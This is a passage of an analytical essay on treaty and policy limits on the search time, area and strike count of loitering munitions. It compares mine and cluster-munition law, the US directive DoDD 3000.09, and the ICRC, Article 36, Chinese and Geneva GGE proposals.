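Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand need not meet these standards if they are inside a marked and fenced area that troops monitor to keep civilians out. Some mines that throw their fragments in one direction need no fence for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that laid them and troops still keep civilians away. The rule is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the Protocol sets no deadline in days.

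The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in 2008, sets limits on the number and weight of submunitions, not on time. It bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but its definition excludes those that meet five conditions. According to the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), such a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and must have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The definition sets no failure rate or deadline.

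| Weapon | What ends or bounds the danger | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Free-floating mine (1907) | One hour after loss of control | None stated |
| Torpedo (1907) | Missing its target | None stated |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine (1996) | 30 days, with a back-up by 120 days | 90%, then 99.9% |
| Scattered anti-vehicle mine (1996) | The end of its military purpose | An "effective" mechanism, to the extent feasible |
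| Exempt submunitions (2008) | Fewer than ten, with one target object each | None stated |

The ICRC recounts that an overwhelming majority of states soon decided that such limits on anti-personnel mines were not enough, and in 1997 they agreed on a treaty that bans these mines altogether. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. This history suggests that a time limit can make a weapon less dangerous without making it acceptable, especially when its victims are people on foot.

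### What carries over to a weapon that searches

Under the one-hour rule, the hour begins when control ends. For a Harpy, control ends at launch, so on the 65-minute flight to an area 200 kilometres away it would have to become harmless five minutes before it arrived. The rule would restrict a Harop much less, because its hour would begin only if the operator lost the radio link. If applied to aircraft, the rule would therefore favour users who keep control for longer.

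After one hour, a mine drifting in a current of four kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 50 square kilometres. A Harpy flying at 185 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 107,500 square kilometres, more than 2,000 times as much. A time limit therefore also keeps a drifting mine's area fairly small, but a flying munition needs a separate limit on area.

The torpedo rule is hard to apply to a searching munition because it depends on somebody having chosen a target, and the munition has no target until it finds an object. The nearest equivalent might be a rule that the munition may dive once and must then make itself harmless. The Harpy, by contrast, can go back to circling if the radar stops transmitting during its dive.

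Mine rules also deal mostly with a different danger, which is mines that stay active after the fighting has moved on. A mine that destroys itself after 30 days spares farmers who return later. A munition with nine hours of fuel runs out long before such a limit would apply, and it threatens civilians chiefly while the attacker still wants it to work. To protect them, a limit has to end the search while the munition still has military value, which requires the attacker to give up much more.

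The fences and warning signs used for minefields would not work for these weapons, because nobody can fence off the forty square kilometres in which a munition may dive. Reliability standards for mines are easier to apply, because a munition that fails to self-destruct and comes down with a live warhead leaves much the same hazard as a dud mine. A treaty could require a low failure rate and a back-up that works differently from the self-destruct mechanism.

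Proving a very low failure rate takes many tests. If a mechanism passes 29 tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 10% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Running that many tests is practical for a cheap mine or for a timer on a laboratory bench, but hardly for complete munitions in flight.

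### The American time-and-area clause

For U.S. forces, the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operators. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues.

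When the permitted time runs out, the weapon must stop by default, and the operator's silence does not count as permission to continue. A munition without a receiver cannot get new input, so it can comply only by ending the engagement. A time limit works much like scheduled renewal of permission, except that the first permission may last for the whole mission.

In the 2012 version, the U.S. Department of Defense required a timeframe but did not mention geography. Scharre (2023), in notes on the revised text, marks the reference to area as new and points out that the department weakened the standard of proof. In 2012 its measures had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, but since 2023 they only have to "provide sufficient confidence". The later wording is more realistic, because no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, but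 it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The time-and-area clause sets no numerical limits and requires only that the weapon stay within the limits the commander intended. A commander who plans a nine-hour search over forty square kilometres of farmland complies if the munition stays within those limits, even if nine hours is far too long for the information behind the launch to remain reliable. Other parts of the directive require compliance with the law of war, so the commander would still have to justify the nine hours.

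The scope of the clause is also a little unclear, because it refers to "engagements". If an engagement starts only when a munition selects a radar, a literal reader could apply the limit to the final dive and ignore the hours of searching. The limit on area would then have little effect, so the clause probably covers the search as well.

The clause may not last in its present form. The White House set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum that set this deadline also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. A directive is internal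 policy, so the government can loosen or drop the clause without asking any other state.

### What the ICRC, Article 36 and China propose

The ICRC wants a treaty that makes limits compulsory for every autonomous weapon the treaty does not ban. Users would have to limit how long and where the weapon operates, and how many engagements it can undertake. They could use it only against objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The limits on time and area follow from the ICRC's requirement to judge every possible strike in advance. The ICRC does not specify a maximum duration, area or number of engagements.

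The ICRC proposes limits in addition to human control. People must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time "to the maximum extent feasible", and an automatic mechanism may take over only where this is not feasible. The ICRC seems to have borrowed part of this scheme from the rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines. That rule requires, as far as feasible, a back-up mechanism that disables a mine once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC's paper uses nearly the same words for autonomous weapons, but it applies the feasibility test to supervision and makes the mechanism compulsory wherever supervision is not feasible.

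A munition cannot detect when it no longer serves a military purpose, so someone has to translate that purpose into a time or an event before launch. That was easy for the patrol that protected bombers until 10 a.m. But if a munition's purpose is to suppress enemy radars in general, that purpose could last for the rest of the war and so sets almost no time limit.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for new rules on weapons, commented on an early draft from the UN expert group in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*. It counts limits on types of targets, duration, geographical scope and scale among the core elements of meaningful human control. On this view, an officer who confines a munition to one valley for twenty minutes exercises some control even if the officer cannot communicate with it afterwards.

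Article 36 adds the condition that users must adequately understand the weapon and its likely effects where they use it. A geographic limit is of little use to an officer who does not know what could trigger a strike inside it. In its comments on the draft, the organisation called the lack of a clear requirement of this kind one of two main gaps. The other was that the draft did not deal properly with weapons that target people.

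In a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features. One is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. The others are that the weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, has indiscriminate effects, and can learn and extend its own abilities beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons would be ones that people can suspend at any time.

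If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover very few. China has itself bought the Harpy, which apparently nobody can recall. Because the Harpy does not learn, the ban would not cover it however long it searched, but it would not meet China's description of an acceptable weapon either. Most searching munitions that cannot be stopped would likewise fall between the two categories. China's proposal also leaves open whether a munition that destroys itself after six hours counts as one that cannot be terminated.

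### The Geneva draft

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has been working on a "rolling text" that its chair revises between meetings. Its mandate was to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be a binding treaty.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains three clauses on limits and deactivation. States should:

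- limit "or otherwise" restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapons can undertake autonomously;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons have self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms;
- limit the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely.

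Under a further clause, states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. Otherwise, a munition authorised to search for an hour could extend its search beyond that limit if it found nothing.

The November 2024 draft of these clauses, as quoted by Article 36, listed "scale of the operation" beside duration and geographical scope. By December 2025, scale had become the general heading and the number of engagements was a separate item in the list. The target restriction became vaguer. The 2024 draft referred to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars, while the later version refers to "military objects" without defining the term. A user could argue that it includes a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed.

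The perimeter clause is much weaker than the mine rule it resembles. Amended Protocol II requires troops to mark, fence and monitor the perimeter to keep civilians out. The Geneva draft only requires a perimeter to be "defined", so an officer could draw one around forty square kilometres containing ten inhabited villages and still comply with that part of the clause.

The draft recommends all these measures with the word "should" rather than requiring them. A later paragraph adds that states "must" take them into account in design, development and use, but a state can take a measure into account and then decide against it. The draft also contains prohibitions, including one on using autonomous weapons when the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. A nine-hour search over a crowded city would probably break that prohibition, whatever perimeter the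 user had set. The measures therefore matter most in less obvious cases, such as a two-hour search over farmland, where the draft requires states only to take them into account.

| | Time and area | Number of strikes | If nobody can stop the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | As the commander and operators intend | Not mentioned in the clause | The weapon must end the engagement when it cannot stay within the limits |
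| ICRC proposal | Compulsory limits, and no civilians present | Compulsory limit | Compulsory self-destruction or self-neutralisation |
| Chinese proposal | No limits among the five features | No limit among the five features | A ban, if the weapon also has the other four features |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Limits recommended, within a defined perimeter | Limit recommended | Self-deactivation or a similar mechanism is enough |

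Work on the draft continued in 2026. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a new version dated 5 June and a final report from the group's last session of the year, which ended on 4 September. The June version excludes cases where people determine the specific target or group of targets, an exclusion that does not appear in the December text. This matters because the limits apply only to weapons that meet the definition. A guided bomb that a pilot has assigned to one tank does not need a cap on its search. But if an officer could describe every radar of an enemy brigade as one specific "group", the exclusion might also cover a munition that spends hours looking for them.

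### What "and/or" permits

The deactivation clause in the December draft allows a state to build a weapon that people can switch off, one that switches itself off, or one with both features. Suppose a munition has nine hours of fuel, and displaced families reach a village in its search area one hour after launch. If the munition can receive orders, its operators need five minutes to notice the families and decide to stop the attack. They then wait an average of 15 minutes for the next half-hourly contact, so a recall takes about 20 minutes. If the munition has a timer, it runs out after six hours. The table shows how long the families remain at risk if the munition does not strike anything first.

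| Design | If the link works | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Human deactivation only | About 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| Self-deactivation only | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Both | About 20 minutes | 5 hours |

All three designs satisfy the clause, but only a munition with both a timer and a receiver can end the danger to the families quickly when the link works and before the fuel runs out when it does not. If the clause used "and", every weapon would need both. Under the existing wording, a state could comply with a timer alone, even if adding a receiver would have been cheap and easy.

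The draft also departs most clearly from the ICRC's proposal here. The ICRC would accept a mechanism instead of human intervention only when intervention is not feasible, and the draft's "and/or" removes that condition. This suits armed forces that expect heavy jamming or do not want their munitions to transmit, and it probably made agreement easier. The general duties of precaution would still apply, so an attacker with a choice of weapons might have to use one that a human can stop, but the clause itself would give states no reason to buy such weapons.

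The draft also does not state how soon self-deactivation must happen. A timer that runs out after nine hours, when the fuel does too, would meet the wording but protect only people who later come across the wreckage.

### The November 2026 conference

At their five-yearly review conference in November 2026, CCW member states extended work on autonomous weapons but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The limits in the draft therefore remain proposals.

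This fell well short of what treaty supporters had wanted. In 2023, the president of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had asked states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. Before the March 2025 session, Article 36 argued that the draft already reflected broad agreement on many points and that states should base a legal instrument on it. At a March 2026 side event listed by UNODA, Stop Killer Robots presented the end of the group's mandate and the coming conference as an opportunity to act on a decade of work.

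Russia, India and the United States had all opposed a binding treaty in earlier rounds, arguing that existing law was sufficient or that a treaty would be premature. Because the group works by consensus, a few reluctant states can hold back a large majority. This also helps explain the draft's soft wording, since any participant could have blocked a clause it strongly opposed.

### Fixed caps or case-by-case limits

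None of the current proposals contains a numerical limit like the one hour set in 1907 or the 30 days set in 1996. States could add one, for example by forbidding autonomous weapons from searching for more than an hour without a new human decision. They could instead let users set a limit for each attack, as the American directive does and the Geneva draft recommends.

A fixed cap is easy to apply. Engineers can build it into the weapon, officers don't have to estimate how quickly a village might fill with people, and an investigator can compare the time of activation with the time of the strike. A cap also helps a cautious officer resist pressure from a commander who wants another half-hour, because the commander can usually find reasons to revise an estimate but would have to break a rule to exceed a cap.

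The main difficulty is that a safe duration depends heavily on the surroundings. In the earlier illustration, a fact the launch relied on stopped being true at a rate of 10% an hour over farmland and 0.1% an hour over sea that a navy had closed off. Suppose the rate in a city is 100% an hour, so that a fact stays true for one hour on average.

| Surroundings | Search time before the chance of a change reaches 10% | Chance of a change after one hour |
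|---|---|---|
| Closed-off sea | 105 hours | 0.1% |
| Farmland | 63 minutes | 10% |
| City | 6 minutes | 63% |

A one-hour cap would be about right for the farmland, but a hundred times stricter than necessary at sea and ten times too lenient in the city. A six-minute cap would be safe everywhere, but it would in effect ban searching munitions, and the states that own them would not agree to it. A cap long enough for navies to accept would give cities no protection.

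A time limit also doesn't account for a weapon's speed or field of view. A munition that flies at 180 kilometres an hour and examines a strip one kilometre wide can sweep 180 square kilometres in an hour. One that flies twice as fast and examines a strip twice as wide can sweep 720. If states capped only time, manufacturers could compensate with faster weapons and better sensors, and a weapon would pass just as many objects that it could mistake for a target.

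Limits on the number of strikes work differently from limits on time or area. The next table shows the chance that a weapon strikes at least one wrong object, assuming, as before, 0.005 false matches and 0.018 true matches per square kilometre.

| Area searched | One strike allowed | Three strikes allowed | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sq km | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 40 sq km | 13% | 18% | 18% |
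| 100 sq km | 20% | 36% | 39% |

A cap of three strikes makes almost no difference to the risk, because a weapon in these conditions seldom finds more than three things to strike. A cap of one roughly halves the risk over 100 square kilometres. Reducing the area from 100 to 10 square kilometres has a much larger effect, cutting the risk for a weapon without a strike limit from 39% to about 5%. The stronger reason to limit strikes is that the attacker has to stop and look before allowing another. If an aircraft must wait for a new decision after each missile, someone can notice a mistake before the aircraft repeats it.

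A limit per weapon is easy to get round, however. A battery can launch 54 Harpys, each with one warhead, so a cap of one strike per weapon would still allow all 54 strikes. The Geneva draft partly deals with this by referring to the scale of "the operation" and to weapons in the plural. A state could read that as a limit on the whole salvo, but the draft does not require that reading.

Attackers could also respond to a time cap by launching munitions one after another. As with the six one-hour searches over farmland, this makes civilians safer only if somebody checks the area again before every launch. If the crew fires the next munition without checking, the cap mainly makes the attack more expensive. A useful cap would therefore have to require a new assessment for each activation.

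Armed forces also object that if a treaty limited every search to one hour, a radar crew that saw a munition arrive would know it could switch off its radar, wait an hour and start again. The attacker could launch at irregular intervals so that the crew would not know when it was safe to restart, but this would use more munitions. Limits that an officer sets for each mission avoid this problem because they can stay secret.

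Case-by-case limits have the opposite weakness. The people who set them also want the attack to succeed, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a limit was reasonable. Under time pressure, an officer may enter the longest search the fuel allows. A recommendation to limit duration would not prevent this if it included no figure and no reporting requirement.

The mine treaties show that states can combine fixed limits with case-by-case judgement. Amended Protocol II, which covers land mines (sea mines have a separate treaty), sets fixed periods for some mines. It also requires all feasible precautions, taking into account a minefield's short- and long-term effects on civilians and the availability of alternatives, so using a mine that destroys itself on day 29 of a 30-day limit can still be unlawful. The rules also vary with the conditions. They are stricter for mines outside fenced areas, though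 some closely watched mines may be left unfenced for up to 72 hours.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the same pattern. It might allow long searches over sea areas closed to civilian ships, a maximum of one hour over open country and no independent search over towns. Each figure would be a ceiling, and the officer would still have to justify the limits set for each attack. Borderline places, such as fishing grounds or a valley with three hamlets, would cause disputes. But graded ceilings would avoid the worst fault of a single cap, and they would give outsiders a firmer standard to check against than an officer's private estimate.

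Users may come to treat the maximum as the normal setting. An officer who knows that buses will arrive in 40 minutes may feel entitled to use the full hour because the treaty allows it. Training and legal advice can counter this, but people applying a numerical limit will still be tempted to consider only the number.

### Checking that users keep to the limits

Inspectors can take a mine apart and examine its timer, but a munition's limits on time and area may be only software settings, and a technician could change one hour to nine without leaving any visible trace. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether the limits apply at all. Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". DefenseScoop found the Pentagon largely reluctant to say how it has used Directive 3000.09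 or which weapons have gone through the review that the directive requires.

Physical limits are easier to check than software limits because an inspector can measure a fuel tank or battery, and a small one restricts a munition's endurance whatever its software permits. But the Harop needs its nine hours of endurance even when a person supervises it. A treaty that capped fuel would therefore also restrict human-controlled weapons, which many states regard as safer.

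Limits on area have a technical weakness that limits on time do not. A munition must determine its position to stay inside a boundary, whereas a clock runs without any outside signal. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation, and the error in the munition's estimated position grows by two kilometres an hour, then after three hours a munition with an estimated position five kilometres inside the boundary could be one kilometre outside it. Its users would have to leave a wide margin, end the search early or fit a second method of navigation, such as comparing camera images with stored terrain data.

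Records are a more promising form of checking, and the mine rules again provide a model. Under the CCW Protocol, anyone who scatters mines must record their number and type, the date and time they were laid, and how long they take to self-destruct. When active hostilities end, the parties must, with some exceptions, give the other side and the UN Secretary-General information about mines in areas they no longer control. A similar record for a searching munition could include when it was activated, when it expires, the boundary, the permitted number of strikes and the facts on which the launch depended.

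Records would not stop an unlawful strike while the munition was in the air. An army could also falsify them, though that takes effort and usually involves several people. If a munition struck a village three hours after activation and the record showed a limit of one hour, investigators would know that the limit had failed or somebody had changed it. If the record showed a limit of nine hours, they could ask the officer to justify expecting the farms to stay empty that long.
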